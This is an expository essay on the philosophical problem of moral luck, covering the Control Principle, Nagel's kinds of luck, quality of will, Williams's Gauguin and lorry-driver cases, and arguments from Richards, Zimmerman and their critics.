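# Moral luck: judging agents by their results or by the quality of their will

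## What moral luck is

Moral luck occurs when people correctly judge an agent for something that depends significantly on factors outside the agent's control. The usual example is two normally conscientious drivers who both forget to have their brakes checked, and whose brakes then fail. One driver rolls over an empty crossing and stops against a kerb. The other hits a child on the crossing and kills her. Neither driver controlled whether a child would be there. Many people would still blame the second driver more, and the second driver would probably agree with them.

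Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether the extra blame is a mistake. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" in a 1976 paper. He later wrote that he had expected it to suggest an oxymoron, since many people think immunity to luck is essential to morality. Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979), a later version of his reply to Williams, gave the definition and the list of kinds from which most of the debate starts. Both philosophers argued from cases, including a lorry driver and a painter who deserts his family.

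### The Control Principle

The problem of moral luck begins with a principle that sounds obvious, that people are morally assessable only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. Dana Nelkin calls this the Control Principle in *Moral Luck*, her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2004, last revised January 2025). She draws the corollary that two people ought not to be morally assessed differently if the only differences between them come from factors beyond their control.

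Ordinary excuses seem to support the principle. People tend to be less angry at a stranger who stepped on their foot once they learn that somebody pushed her. If two drivers follow every rule of the road and a dog runs under the wheels of one of them, few people think worse of that driver than of the other, although they may expect him to feel worse.

According to Nagel, moral luck occurs when a significant aspect of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control, yet people still treat him in that respect as an object of moral judgment. This definition describes how people judge, and they may be mistaken to judge that way. Nelkin therefore requires that people *correctly* treat the agent in this way.

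The two drivers neglected the same thing to the same degree, and neither controlled whether the child was there. According to the principle, moral assessment extends no further than what people control. It follows as a corollary that two people who match in everything they control deserve the same assessment, and so the two drivers do. If it is correct to blame the second driver more, the corollary is false, and so is the principle that implies it. Anyone who keeps the principle must therefore say that the extra blame is an error and that moral luck of this sort does not exist.

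One could restrict the principle so that it covers luck in results, for example, but not luck in character. Many philosophers take a mixed position like this, though Nelkin thinks it is very hard to find a principled reason for drawing the line in one place rather than another. Nagel considers dropping the principle altogether, as a plausible hypothesis that counterexamples have refuted, but he rejects this option. He argues that when people notice another way in which an agent lacked control, they feel their judgment weaken, rather than merely working out what the principle would imply. He compares this to scepticism about knowledge, where doubts also grow out of the ordinary standards people use to check each other's claims.

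In this debate, luck means only a lack of control. The everyday notion involves more, since the sun's rising is beyond everyone's control and nobody calls it lucky. Some philosophers, including Neil Levy, have wanted an account based on a fuller notion of luck, but the debate from Kant to Nagel is about control.

### Four kinds of luck

Nagel finds roughly four ways in which luck gets into the things that people judge.

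- Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out. Two men shoot at their victims with the same intent, and one victim happens to trip just as the bullet arrives.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices an agent faces. A man who would run from danger lives out his life without meeting any, and his moral record stays clean.
- Constitutive luck is luck in the traits and dispositions an agent has. An envious woman congratulates her rivals cordially and does nothing to spoil their success, and people still think worse of her for an envy that she never chose.
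- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine an agent's choices. Suppose that the state of the world before a driver was born, together with the laws of nature, settled that he would put off his visit to the garage. It is then hard to see how the delay was up to him. This is in effect the problem of free will.

Setting aside one kind of luck tends to reveal another. Someone who stops blaming the unlucky driver for the death can still blame both drivers for their carelessness. But whether they were careless depended on circumstances, such as a busy week or a garage that closed early. One could instead blame people for what they would do across a range of situations, but that depends on temperament, which genes and upbringing do much to form. Even decisions are subject to luck. Joel Feinberg, a legal philosopher whom Nagel cites, pointed out that a coughing fit can interfere with a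 decision just as something can deflect a bullet. Nagel writes that under this scrutiny the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point". He suspects that the problem has no solution, because people think of themselves and others as agents and cannot reconcile this with the idea that actions are events like any other.

Some philosophers would drop causal luck from the list. Nelkin reports the argument, which she credits to Andrew Latus, that constitutive and circumstantial luck together cover everything causal luck covers. Earlier events shape a choice by making the chooser a certain sort of person or by putting that person in a certain situation, and it is hard to name another way they could. If this is right, dropping causal luck does not reduce the difficulty, because the free will problem still arises when we ask whether people are to blame for acting as their characters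 and situations led them to act.

### What an assessment is about

Two people who seem to disagree about the drivers may be answering different questions. One question is how bad the outcome was, and everyone in the debate agrees that a child's death is far worse than a scraped kerb. A second is whether the drivers acted wrongly. Both were wrong to let their brakes go unchecked, but philosophers can dispute whether the second driver did a further wrong in killing the child. A third is what each driver's conduct shows about their character, and here the drivers look alike because they had the same lapse. The fourth is how much each driver is to blame.

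Nagel emphasizes the difference between judging a person and evaluating an event. Saying that it is bad that something happened, or even that it is bad that a certain man exists, is not yet judging him. A lack of control undermines the judgment of the man but not the evaluation of the event, which is why an earthquake can be terrible and nobody's fault. The Control Principle may therefore hold for some kinds of assessment and not for others. It has no plausibility as a claim about how good or bad outcomes are, and is most compelling as a claim about responsibility, praise and blame. Most of the literature concentrates on these, and the discussion below also focuses mainly on blame.

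Blame has both a scope, which is what a person is to blame for, and a degree, which is how much they are to blame. The second driver may be to blame for more things, a death as well as a neglected car, but it does not obviously follow that this driver is more to blame. Some philosophers accept luck in scope and think that only luck in degree would violate the Control Principle.

### Quality of will

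If results do not determine how much a person is to blame, something else must. One old and popular candidate is the attitude behind the conduct, now called quality of will. This is the regard or disregard for others, or for what matters morally, that an agent's conduct expresses. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson popularized the idea in *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), the text of a 1962 lecture. In his example, someone treads on your hand. The pain may be just as acute whether the person slipped while trying to help or acted in contempt, but the contempt arouses a kind and degree of resentment that the accident does not. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and similar responses reactive attitudes, and takes them to be reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that other people show. Moral indignation is the same sort of reaction on somebody else's behalf.

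According to Strawson, excuses correct a first impression. An agent who injures someone appears to have flouted the demand for goodwill that people make on one another all the time. If he hadn't realised what he was doing, or someone pushed him, that appearance was false. Other pleas, such as that the agent is only a child or has lost touch with reality, lead people to stop resenting him altogether. They take up what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which they see him as someone to manage, treat or train.

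Strawson was writing about determinism, and his example of the trodden hand settles less about luck than it may seem to, because the injury stays the same and only the will varies. The two drivers have the same quality of will but cause different results. A reader can agree that contempt makes a great difference to resentment and still think that a death makes some difference to blame. Concluding that both drivers are equally to blame requires the stronger premise that the degree of blame depends only on quality of will.

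Immanuel Kant made an equally strong claim in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), though about the good will rather than the careless one. He writes that a good will is good because of its volition, not because of anything it brings about. Even if a hostile fate kept it from achieving anything, it would still "shine by its own light" like a jewel, and usefulness could neither add to its value nor take any away. A mere wish is not enough, because the agent must have summoned every means in its power. He argues partly that other causes could have produced the same good effects without the will of any rational being, so the special worth of moral action cannot lie in its effects. Nagel supposes that Kant would have said the same of a bad will that fails to achieve its aim.

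Kant and Strawson mean somewhat different things by "will", and the difference matters for luck. Strawson's goodwill includes affection and esteem. Kant finds no moral worth in kindness that comes from a sympathetic temperament, but he does find it in a naturally cold man who helps because it is his duty. A person may be unable to help caring little about strangers. If blame depends on how much people care, luck in constitution can affect it, but luck in results cannot. A defender of quality of will therefore need not accept the whole Control Principle.

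Adam Smith came closest to describing the case of the two drivers. In a section of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) headed *Of the Influence of Fortune upon the Sentiments of Mankind*, he divides an action into the "intention or affection of the heart", the bodily movement and the consequences. Smith argues that the movement cannot be the basis for praise or blame, because a man who shoots a bird and a man who shoots a person both pull the trigger in the same way. The consequences cannot be the basis either, because they depend on fortune, so only the intention or affection is left. Smith says that everybody accepts this in the abstract but hardly anybody judges by it in particular cases, and he calls this mismatch an irregularity of sentiment.

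Adam Smith gives the example of a man who throws a large stone over a wall into a public street without warning. If nobody is hurt, the man deserves some punishment. If the stone killed a passer-by, the old law of Scotland allowed him to be executed, which Smith considers excessive but not wholly at odds with what people feel. Executing him for the harmless throw would shock everyone, even though his folly and inhumanity are the same in both cases.

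Smith explains the irregularity by the way gratitude and resentment arise. Pleasure and pain trigger them, so a wicked plan that hurts nobody excites less resentment than it deserves, and a slight fault that does great harm excites more. He also thinks the irregularity is useful. If people resented bad designs as strongly as bad deeds, every court would become an inquisition, and if good intentions earned full praise, people would feel little pressure to accomplish anything. He still holds that a man who shoots at an enemy and misses has the same demerit as one who hits.

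### What people judge and what they ought to judge

Smith made two claims that call for different evidence. He claimed that people's sentiments follow the results of an action, which describes how people do judge. He also claimed that sentiments ought to follow the agent's intentions and motives, and no count of opinions can establish how people should judge.

Philosophers use imagined cases and arguments from principle to work out how people ought to judge. They test principles against their considered verdicts on cases and adjust each in light of the other. Experiments that give people such cases and measure the blame they assign provide direct evidence of how people do judge, but only indirect evidence of how they ought to. If participants infer from the child's death that the driver must have been more careless, their verdict responds to carelessness and is poor evidence about luck. As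 Nelkin observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a psychological explanation of the verdicts would still leave the philosophical work to do.

Records from courts, employers and sports teams show how people treat luck when money, liberty or a job depends on it. They are an uncertain guide to what people deserve, because a court may punish a completed crime more heavily than an attempted one for reasons unrelated to how much the criminal is to blame, such as the need to balance deterrence against privacy. Tests of AI models, and reports of incidents in which models did harm, bear on the prior factual question of how far a system's conduct depends on the training and circumstances it happened to get. Whether blame is a fitting response to such a system must again be settled by argument.

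## The cases that Williams and Nagel put forward

Nagel wrote his paper as a reply to Williams for the same 1976 symposium, and the two papers share several examples but use them for different purposes. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, points out that luck in Nagel's cases affects how much blame an agent deserves. Williams wanted to show that luck can decide whether moral assessment applies to an agent in the usual way. Most of the later debate concerns Nagel's question about blame.

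### A painter who leaves his family

The revised version of Williams's *Moral Luck* (1976, revised 1981) targets an idea that he finds in its purest form in Kant, that there is one basic kind of value, moral value, that luck cannot affect. Williams thinks the idea appeals to people because it consoles them. Talent and upbringing are distributed unfairly, but anybody can have a good will. This is a consolation only if moral value matters more than other kinds of value, since equal access to something unimportant is little comfort. Williams attacks a claim that follows from this view, that at the most important level luck cannot settle whether a person was justified in a choice.

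Williams's main example is a painter he calls Gauguin, though he does not limit himself to the facts of the real painter's life. Gauguin turns away from people who have pressing claims on him (a wife and five children, in Nagel's retelling) to live a life in which he can paint. He cares about those claims and knows that neglecting them may be grim, but he cannot know whether he will succeed as a painter. Williams claims that only success can justify the choice. Gauguin has a basis for thinking that he was justified if he succeeds, but not if he fails.

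A moral theorist might look for a rule that could have justified Gauguin's choice beforehand. A rule that lets great artists neglect other claims on them is useless to Gauguin, because he doesn't yet know whether he is one. A rule for people who are convinced that they are great artists would reward obstinacy and self-delusion. Requiring the conviction to be reasonable does not help either. Williams asks whether Gauguin is supposed to consult professors of art.

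Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much good they produce, can say afterwards whether it was better or worse that Gauguin went. Williams thinks this leaves out how he failed. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from ever painting again, his family has suffered for nothing, but he never finds out whether he was wrong. If he arrives, paints for years and turns out to have no great gift, he is proved wrong, because, as Williams puts it, he failed, and not merely his project. Williams calls the kind of luck involved in the injury extrinsic to the project, and luck in having the gift intrinsic to it. Gauguin needs both to be justified, but only bad intrinsic luck shows that he was unjustified.

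The intrinsic luck need not lie in the agent. Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for Vronsky, and the relationship collapses because too much depends on it. If Vronsky had died in an accident, her project would have ended without being a mistake. Instead, it fails because the relationship itself fails, for reasons that lie partly in him.

Most decisions do not depend on their outcomes in this way. Someone who thinks carefully about an investment and loses money can be sorry about the loss but still stand by the decision and be willing to decide the same way next time. This makes sense because she faces many similar decisions and identifies more with her way of making them than with any one result. Gauguin's choice is not one of a series. If he succeeds, his life will get much of its significance from his painting, and he cannot fundamentally regret the choice that led to it.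 If he fails, the project will have proved worthless, and his deepest regrets will be about the decision.

For the same reason, Williams rejects the principle, which he finds in the American political philosopher John Rawls, that a rational person should always act so that he need never blame himself, however things turn out. Williams objects that this assumes the later self will judge by the same standards whatever one chooses now, when the choice helps to shape those standards.

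Nagel agrees that Gauguin's deepest feelings will depend on how his talent develops, but he denies that this shows anything about morality. Williams admits that a successful Gauguin may be unable to justify himself to the people he abandoned. Nagel thinks this suggests only that a person's deepest feelings about his life need not be moral. If they were moral, Gauguin could have correctly said before he left that becoming a great painter would justify him, and that leaving would be unforgivable if he failed.

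Williams replies that an action can be justified even though some people rightly complain about it. We may approve of what a politician achieved, and of his choosing to do it, while the people he cheated have a legitimate grievance and need not accept his justification. Williams also insists that Gauguin, unlike a man who never cared about his family, takes a risk within morality. If Gauguin fails, he has regrets about his family and nothing to set against those regrets. But Williams finally concedes that what success gives Gauguin may not be a *moral* justification.

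Lang considers six readings of what could justify Gauguin and finds difficulties in all of them. If the value of the paintings justified him, it would make no difference whether he failed through injury or lack of talent, and Anna, who had only her own happiness to gain, could not have been justified in the same way. The absence of regret might not justify him either, since he might feel none only because he had stopped caring, which would be a fault in him. Lang thinks the text best fits a reading on which success changes Gauguin's outlook, so that he comes to endorse a choice he once found morally troubling. But a defender of Kant's view can accept this and say that Gauguin has simply left his moral concerns behind. The case alone cannot settle whether Gauguin would be right to see his choice that way.

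### The lorry driver and agent-regret

In Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who hears about the accident can feel regret in the general sense, which Williams describes as the thought of how much better it would have been if things had gone otherwise. Williams uses "agent-regret" for the regret that people can feel only about their own past actions, which focuses on how they might have acted differently. A passenger in the cab who saw the accident will not feel what the driver feels unless he starts to think that he could have prevented it.

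Friends will try to comfort the driver by moving him towards the passenger's point of view, and Williams thinks they are right to try. But we would have doubts about a driver who adopted it too quickly. He may want to do something for the victim's family, even if it can only be a gesture.

Offering compensation does not always express agent-regret, since a person may pay because it would be unfair for the victim to bear the cost. As a test, Williams suggests imagining that an insurance company will pay the victim and that somebody else has paid the premiums. If this would settle the agent's unease, he regards the damage externally, as he might regard damage that anyone else had caused. Most people could take this attitude to a dented gate. But insurance cannot make up for a child's death, and the driver may feel that he should still do something.

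Williams says little about what it means to see one's own action externally. In *Bernard Williams on regarding one's own action purely externally*, Wojtowicz (2018) considers several interpretations, including that the agent fails to recognise what they have done, and concludes that none of them captures what Williams meant.

Guilt differs from agent-regret because it involves the thought that one did wrong. Williams draws a similar contrast with remorse, in the philosophical sense that covers only voluntary acts. Neither remorse nor a spectator's regret fits the lorry driver's feeling, because he did not kill the child voluntarily and was not a spectator. Agent-regret can also accompany choices that were voluntary and right. Someone with two conflicting duties may choose the better course and still regret what they did to the person they let down.

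Nagel says that a faultless driver will feel terrible but will not have to reproach himself, so the case is not yet one of moral luck. Williams uses the case to argue that a person's sense of who they are includes what they have actually done, much of which was never under the control of their will. In his view, someone who treated every unintended result of their actions as a matter for the insurers could not keep their identity as an agent. He mentions Oedipus, who unknowingly killed his father and married his mother. In Sophocles' last play about him, Oedipus says that he did not do it, although his exile and blindness show that he did.

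Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, calls agent-regret a peculiar sentiment, since the driver seems to feel something like self-reproach over conduct that was plainly without fault. Williams accepts that people can punish themselves irrationally, but he thinks it would be a kind of insanity never to have such feelings about anyone. The driver is mistaken if his feeling includes the belief that he was careless, but if he wishes he had taken another road and wants to do something for the family, it is hard to say what his mistake would be.

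The lorry driver was justified in being on the road, and this does not spare him agent-regret, so Lang finds it unclear why success should spare Gauguin, who left his family on purpose. Williams could answer that the driver would gladly give up his justification if the accident could be undone, whereas a successful Gauguin would not give up his. But Gauguin might be glad that he succeeded and still regret how he did it.

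### Wolf's nameless virtue

Agent-regret could explain why people react differently to two equally careless drivers even if neither is more to blame. Perhaps a driver who killed a child ought to respond differently from one who didn't, and onlookers mistake this for a difference in blame. The philosopher Susan Wolf develops a similar idea in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001). She calls the view that equal recklessness deserves equal blame the rationalist position and the opposing view the irrationalist one, though she asks readers not to let the labels prejudice them. On first reflection she finds the rationalist position easier to justify, but she is partly sympathetic to both positions and not fully satisfied with either.

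Wolf proposes, in Nelkin's summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that there is an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, even consequences that one is not responsible for. She compares it to generosity, because a person who has it is willing to give more than justice requires. A driver with this virtue would not point out that he was no more careless than thousands of others who got home safely. *Being Moved*, a thesis on Wolf and Heidegger, argues that the virtue does not go far enough to do justice to Wolf's irrationalist side.

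One objection Nelkin reports to using the virtue to explain moral luck away comes from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. He argues that if people ought to blame themselves more when they cause greater harm, there is good reason to accept moral luck and none left to deny it. This objection is strong only if the virtue consists in blaming oneself. The lorry driver's case suggests that it need not, because he can visit the family and try to make amends while knowing that he did nothing wrong. Wolf's defenders can say that careless drivers should do the same, on top of whatever blame they deserve for their carelessness. But they must then say that a careless driver who blames himself more because the child died is making an understandable mistake.

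Darren Domsky objects that Wolf describes people's reactions incompletely. We want the driver who killed a child to blame himself more, but we also judge that he *is* more to blame. The virtue Wolf describes explains why people would think badly of a driver who shrugged off the death, but many people would probably still blame a driver who accepted full responsibility more than one who hit nobody. Those judgments need another explanation, possibly that people infer greater carelessness from the worse result.

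### Nagel's murderers, drivers and camp officers

Nagel begins with ordinary judgments. An attempted murder may fail because the victim was wearing a bullet-proof vest or because a bird flew into the path of the bullet. The law punishes the failed murderer less than the successful one, even when their intentions are alike. Nagel's lorry driver, who kills a child, is a case of moral luck if he was slightly negligent, for example by not having his brakes checked. He will blame himself for the death, but if no child had appeared, he would have blamed himself only slightly for the brakes.

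Nagel argues that these reactions are more than passing moods, because people can state the verdict for each outcome before they know which one occurred. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while rushing upstairs, that if the baby has drowned he has done something awful, and that otherwise he has merely been careless. An onlooker could say the same. Nagel finds no convincing judgment of this form in Gauguin's case, so he doubts that the case belongs to morality.

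Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence and attempted crime, overall blame seems to equal the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This would explain why the faultless driver deserves no blame, since zero fault gives zero blame whatever the harm. Taken literally, the formula would also mean that harmless negligence deserves no blame, which Nagel does not believe, so it can only be a rough guide.

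In some political cases, the result can change the verdict from praise to blame. The Decembrists were Russian rebels who persuaded troops to rise against Tsar Nicholas I in 1825. If they had established a constitutional government, Nagel writes, they would be heroes. They failed, and they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishments of the soldiers who followed them. But Nagel thinks some actions are so bad or so risky that no result could make them all right.

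Nagel's other famous example concerns circumstances. A man who served as a concentration camp officer might have lived peacefully and hurt nobody if the Nazis had never taken power. Another man, who lives that way in Argentina, might have become such an officer if he had not left Germany on business in 1930. Later philosophers usually retell the story with a Nazi collaborator and a counterpart whose company sends him to Argentina in 1929. Nagel extends the point to ordinary Germans, most of whom he thinks are culpable for failing to oppose the regime. People in other countries never faced that test. Even if some would have behaved just as badly, Nagel says they are not similarly culpable, because we judge people for what they do and not only for what they would have done. Some philosophers reply that the man in Argentina is equally to blame if he would have done the same as the officer.

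### How agency shrinks to a point

Nagel then asks what happens if we consistently refuse to judge people for anything they could not control. He starts with results. It seems irrational to blame someone for a bird's flight, so we set aside whatever happened after the choice. This leaves an inner act of will, which we assess by its motive and intention, much as Adam Smith thought we should.

An act of will comes from a person with a certain temperament. A greedy or cowardly man may behave perfectly through a huge effort of will. He cannot help his feelings, so on this argument we should set them aside too, as Kant did with natural sympathy, and assess only his choice. Nagel finds this conclusion unacceptable, even though he thinks the argument is strong. People go on condemning envy and conceit, and he says that these judgments return involuntarily as soon as the argument ends.

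The remaining choice was a response to a particular situation. The camp officer and the man in Argentina faced different choices because one had moved abroad, and neither controlled the rise of the Nazis. If we subtract the situation, we can no longer judge the officer more harshly on the grounds that only he was tested.

We are left with what Nagel calls the stripped-down acts of the will. But these acts also have causes that go back to circumstances outside the will's control. Once we subtract what those circumstances contribute, the area of genuine agency shrinks to a point without extension, and nothing remains for which the person can be responsible. Nagel's paradox is that people are responsible only for what they do, but what they do results from a great deal that they do not do.

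Nagel uses the same principle at every stage, so anyone who accepts it for the bird and the bullet needs a reason to reject it later. A critic could instead question whether controlling an action requires controlling everything it depends on. A driver controls her car although she did not build the road. Nagel considers a similar reply, which he calls brazening it out. On this view a murderer is responsible for the murder because he committed it, even if he would not have become a murderer in other circumstances. Nagel objects that this fails to explain why people feel their judgment weaken when they notice a lack of control.

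Nagel traces the conflict to two ways of seeing a person. From the inside, people have a rough sense of where they end and the rest of the world begins, and they feel pride or guilt about what they do. They extend this internal view to other people when they blame them. From the outside, the same actions are events with causes, which we can deplore or celebrate but not blame. Nagel says that people cannot give up either view, and he admits that he has no account of the internal one. His objection to simply standing by our moral judgments therefore depends on a claim about how people react, and someone whose judgments do not weaken under the external view has less reason to be troubled.

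### Williams's Postscript

Nagel treats the conflict as a problem within ordinary moral thought, whereas Williams came to treat it as a problem with one conception of morality. In *Moral luck: a postscript* (1993), Williams says that his original essay may have encouraged misunderstandings, because readers could take the "morality" he found difficulty with to mean any scheme that regulates relations between people through informal sanctions and internalized dispositions. He suggests using "ethics" for this general idea and keeping "morality" for a local system that puts special emphasis on resisting luck and insists that moral reasoning should end in obligations.

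On Nelkin's reading, this distinction lets Williams deny that moral luck exists. Morality, in his narrow sense, is by definition resistant to luck, so luck cannot change a moral verdict. But luck can change the overall value of a decision, as Williams thinks it does for Gauguin. If so, some other value competes with moral value and may outweigh it. Morality can then be free of luck only if it is not the supreme value. Williams thinks this removes much of the point of morality, which was supposed to shelter people from luck in what matters most. He would rather we care about ethics, which concerns how we ought to live.

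Nelkin raises doubts about both parts of the argument. If the painter was not justified in any sense, his case does not show that anything competes with morality. And morality may serve a purpose without being supreme. Someone can want a fair way of assigning blame for broken promises without believing that it matters more than anything else in life.

The new vocabulary does not help Gauguin much either. Lang notes that in the Postscript, ethics in the broad sense includes concern for the people one's actions directly affect, particularly those to whom one owes special care. Gauguin has abandoned such people, so he is open to ethical as well as moral criticism. Williams also asks in the Postscript how it would comfort a man whom everyone hates and despises to hear that these reactions are not *moral* ones. Lang responds that if the label makes so little difference, it is unclear what Gauguin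 gains when success protects him from moral criticism in particular.

Lang concludes that Williams's wider attack on morality in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) does not depend on the Gauguin case. There, Williams calls the morality system a misconception of life. Queloz (2022) argues in *A Shelter from Luck* that we can understand what holds the system together only if we have enough sympathy with it to see which human concerns it addresses.

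### What imagined cases can show

These cases are all stories, so Williams and Nagel could hold everything fixed except one thing. In real life, two would-be murderers never differ only in whether a bird flew into the bullet's path. Readers who accept that nothing else differs but still blame one of them more cannot consistently hold that blame depends only on what people control. The cases can reveal this inconsistency, but they cannot show which belief to give up. Williams claimed only that the thoughts he ascribed to Gauguin and Anna were possible and coherent, and that there was no ground for condemning them as irrational.

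Readers may not fully accept what they are told to assume in these cases. Nagel stipulates that the two murderers had the same intentions, but nobody could know this outside a story. Someone who succeeds in a murder has usually given better evidence of being committed to it than someone who fails. Similarly, a driver who hit a child may have looked away for half a second longer than the driver who stopped. Readers are used to judging people on such evidence and may keep doing so even when told to ignore it. Their verdicts may then reflect a suspicion about the agent's will that the story has ruled out.

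The case of the man in Argentina requires a bigger assumption than the murder case. The successful and the attempted murderer both fired a gun, but the man in Argentina did nothing to show how he would have behaved if he had stayed in Germany. Nagel writes only that he *might* have become a concentration camp officer. Readers who imagine that he certainly would have are judging a different man, and there may be no fact about what he would have done.

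Familiar facts can also influence readers' judgments. Williams tells readers to set aside the historical facts about Gauguin, but most of them know that the real painter became famous, and they may find his choice more reasonable than they would if the story ended before he reached Tahiti. Nagel mentions the penalties for attempted and completed murder, and readers who know that the law treats the two differently may assume that blame differs in the same way, though the law can have other reasons. A story can leave out famous painters and courts, but it is harder to keep readers from guessing about the driver's state of mind, and experimenters have had to ask them what they assumed.

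## Arguments that blame should follow the will

Many philosophers who deny moral luck say that people blame the unlucky driver more because of what they guess about his state of mind. This does not show that only the will counts, and philosophers have argued for that separately. Most of their arguments concern luck in results and are much harder to apply to luck in circumstances or character.

### Outcomes as evidence

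According to the epistemic argument, an outcome gives observers fallible evidence about the agent's will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits versions of this argument to Norvin Richards, Nicholas Rescher, Brian Rosebury and Judith Jarvis Thomson.

Causing harm can be evidence of carelessness. Suppose that 10% of drivers are careless and cause harm on 2% of their trips, while the rest are careful and cause harm on 0.2% of theirs. If 100,000 drivers each make one trip, the 10,000 careless drivers cause harm on 200 trips and the 90,000 careful drivers on 180. Careless drivers account for 200 of the 380 harmful trips, or about 53%. An observer who knows only that a driver has caused harm should therefore raise the probability that he is careless from 10% to about 53%.

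Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. It divides the probability that a driver is careless and causes harm by the total probability of harm:

(0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.002) = 0.0020 / 0.0038 ≈ 0.53

A safe trip is much weaker evidence about the driver. Careless drivers make 9,800 of the 99,620 safe trips, so one safe trip lowers the probability of carelessness only from 10% to about 9.8%. Observers who blamed drivers in proportion to the chance that they were careless would blame the driver who caused harm more than five times as much as the one who arrived safely, without giving any weight to the harm itself. But after a hundred safe trips the probability falls to about 1.8%, and one harmful trip then raises it only to about 15%.

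If an observer already knows an agent's will, the outcome provides no further evidence about it. When the observer is certain that a driver neglected his brakes, Bayes' rule keeps the probability of neglect at 100% whether or not he hits a child. The argument therefore implies that anyone who knew that two drivers had been equally careless would have no reason to blame one of them more. Experiments support part of this argument, since people tend to infer that an agent was more negligent when they read that he caused a harmful accident.

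The argument is weakest for judgments people make about themselves. Nagel's parent already knows that he left the baby in the bath, so he is not inferring his carelessness from the outcome when he thinks that a drowning would make what he did awful. A defender can reply that "awful" describes the event more than the parent, or that the parent is adopting the verdict onlookers would reach. Either reply may be right, but neither follows from facts about evidence. Someone who believes that harm adds to blame can accept every step of the calculation and still conclude that the driver who killed a child is more to blame on two counts, because he was probably more careless and because the child died. The calculation accounts for some of the extra blame, but showing that the rest is a mistake takes another argument.

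In a 1984 paper that the Encyclopedia summarizes, Henning Jensen held that two equally negligent drivers deserve equal blame even if only one of them causes harm, but that there are practical reasons to be harsher with that driver. Everybody takes some risks, he argued, and blaming people for every risk would demand so much care that they could hardly function as moral agents. He thought that punishing those who do cause harm, or making them pay compensation, helps to restore their integrity.

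Richards extends the epistemic argument to circumstances. He thinks that the man who moved to Argentina deserves the same judgment as the camp officer if he would have done the same things, but that what people do is often our strongest evidence of what they would do. Suppose that 30% of men with his background would have become officers if they had stayed. We know that the officer became one, but we can give only a 30% probability that the man in Argentina would have. Richards concludes that we might not be entitled to treat the two alike even if they deserve the same judgment. The argument is hard to extend to luck in character. When people condemn a woman for her envy, they are judging the envy itself, and her bad luck in having it is not a gap in their evidence.

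### What an agent would have done

Michael Zimmerman continues Richards's argument and follows the denial of luck to what he calls its "logical conclusion". His 2002 account is the most thorough attempt to keep the Control Principle, and Hartman's *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility* sets it out before arguing against it. Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. In his example, George shoots and kills Henry, while Georg shoots at Henrik and fails to kill him. George is responsible for more things, including a death, but Zimmerman holds that the two men are responsible to the same degree.

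This is harder to maintain if Georg never fires. Suppose a truck blocks his line of sight, so there is no attempt to blame him for. Zimmerman says that the scope of Georg's responsibility is then empty, but that Georg is as responsible as George because he would have freely killed Henrik if the truck had not been there. Zimmerman calls this being responsible *tout court*, without being responsible *for* anything. Thomson describes two judges who would both take a bribe if somebody offered one, but only one of them gets an offer. Zimmerman says they also deserve the same degree of blame.

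Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, calls this move the counterfactual gambit and explains why an opponent of circumstantial luck seems to need it. If luck cannot affect blame, George and Georg are equally to blame. Lowering George's blame to that of a man who has killed nobody would make them equal, but the same reasoning would leave nobody to blame for anything, since for any act we can imagine a counterpart who missed the chance through luck. To keep George as culpable as we normally take murderers to be, we must find some fact about Georg that makes him equally culpable, and the only promising candidate is what he would have done given the chance.

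Zimmerman extends this to character. Perhaps Georg spared Henrik because he was too timid, because he was too thick-skinned to be upset by the insults that would have enraged George, or because he was deaf and never heard them. Zimmerman treats all of these as luck, like the truck. He makes an exception only for traits essential to being Georg, if there are any, since it would make no sense to ask what Georg would have done without them. He concedes that luck may therefore keep some role.

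A drawback of Zimmerman's view is that it makes almost everyone responsible for what they would have done in a vast range of situations they never faced. Hartman imagines mild-mannered Sandra, who in some remote situation would freely have organized the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people, and Job, a janitor who in another would have become a chemist and cured cancer. On Zimmerman's view, Sandra is as blameworthy as someone who actually commits genocide, and Job is as praiseworthy as someone who actually cures cancer. There are endlessly many situations in which a person might have acted well or badly, and Zimmerman admits that his proposal "opens up the floodgates". Andrew Khoury, in his chapter *Moral Luck* for *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*, observes that nearly everyone is then both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy. He doubts that this result differs much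 in practice from scepticism about responsibility, since both largely rule out differences in how blameworthy or praiseworthy people are.

Rik Peels, who also rejects moral luck, counts as luck only what could easily have gone otherwise. On his view, Sandra's genocide is too remote a possibility to count against her. Hartman replies with the case of Ben, an average man whose parents could easily have died in a plane crash. If they had died, he would have killed several people who worked for the airline. Peels must therefore hold Ben blameworthy because of murders he never thought of committing.

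Some philosophers doubt that there are any facts about what people would freely have done. If a free choice is one that earlier events leave open, it is hard to see what could make it true that Georg, who never reached the moment of choice, would have chosen to shoot. If there are no such facts, Zimmerman falls back on probabilities. If there was a 99% probability that Georg would have freely killed Henrik, then either Georg is 99% as responsible as George or there is a 99% chance that he is equally responsible. Zimmerman leans towards the second option.

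Hanna objects that "probably" can be read in two ways. If Zimmerman means that it is probably true that Georg would have shot, he still relies on the facts that his critics deny. If he means only that Georg would probably have shot, then Georg might not have shot, and the difference between the two men is not due to luck alone. Hanna also asks what happens if the truck never appears and Georg decides not to shoot. It is still true that he would probably have shot, yet he is plainly not 99% as responsible as a murderer. Zimmerman could answer that Georg's decision cancels his guilt. But this implies that Georg was almost as guilty as a murderer until he decided, and that he absolved himself by not doing what he would probably have done.

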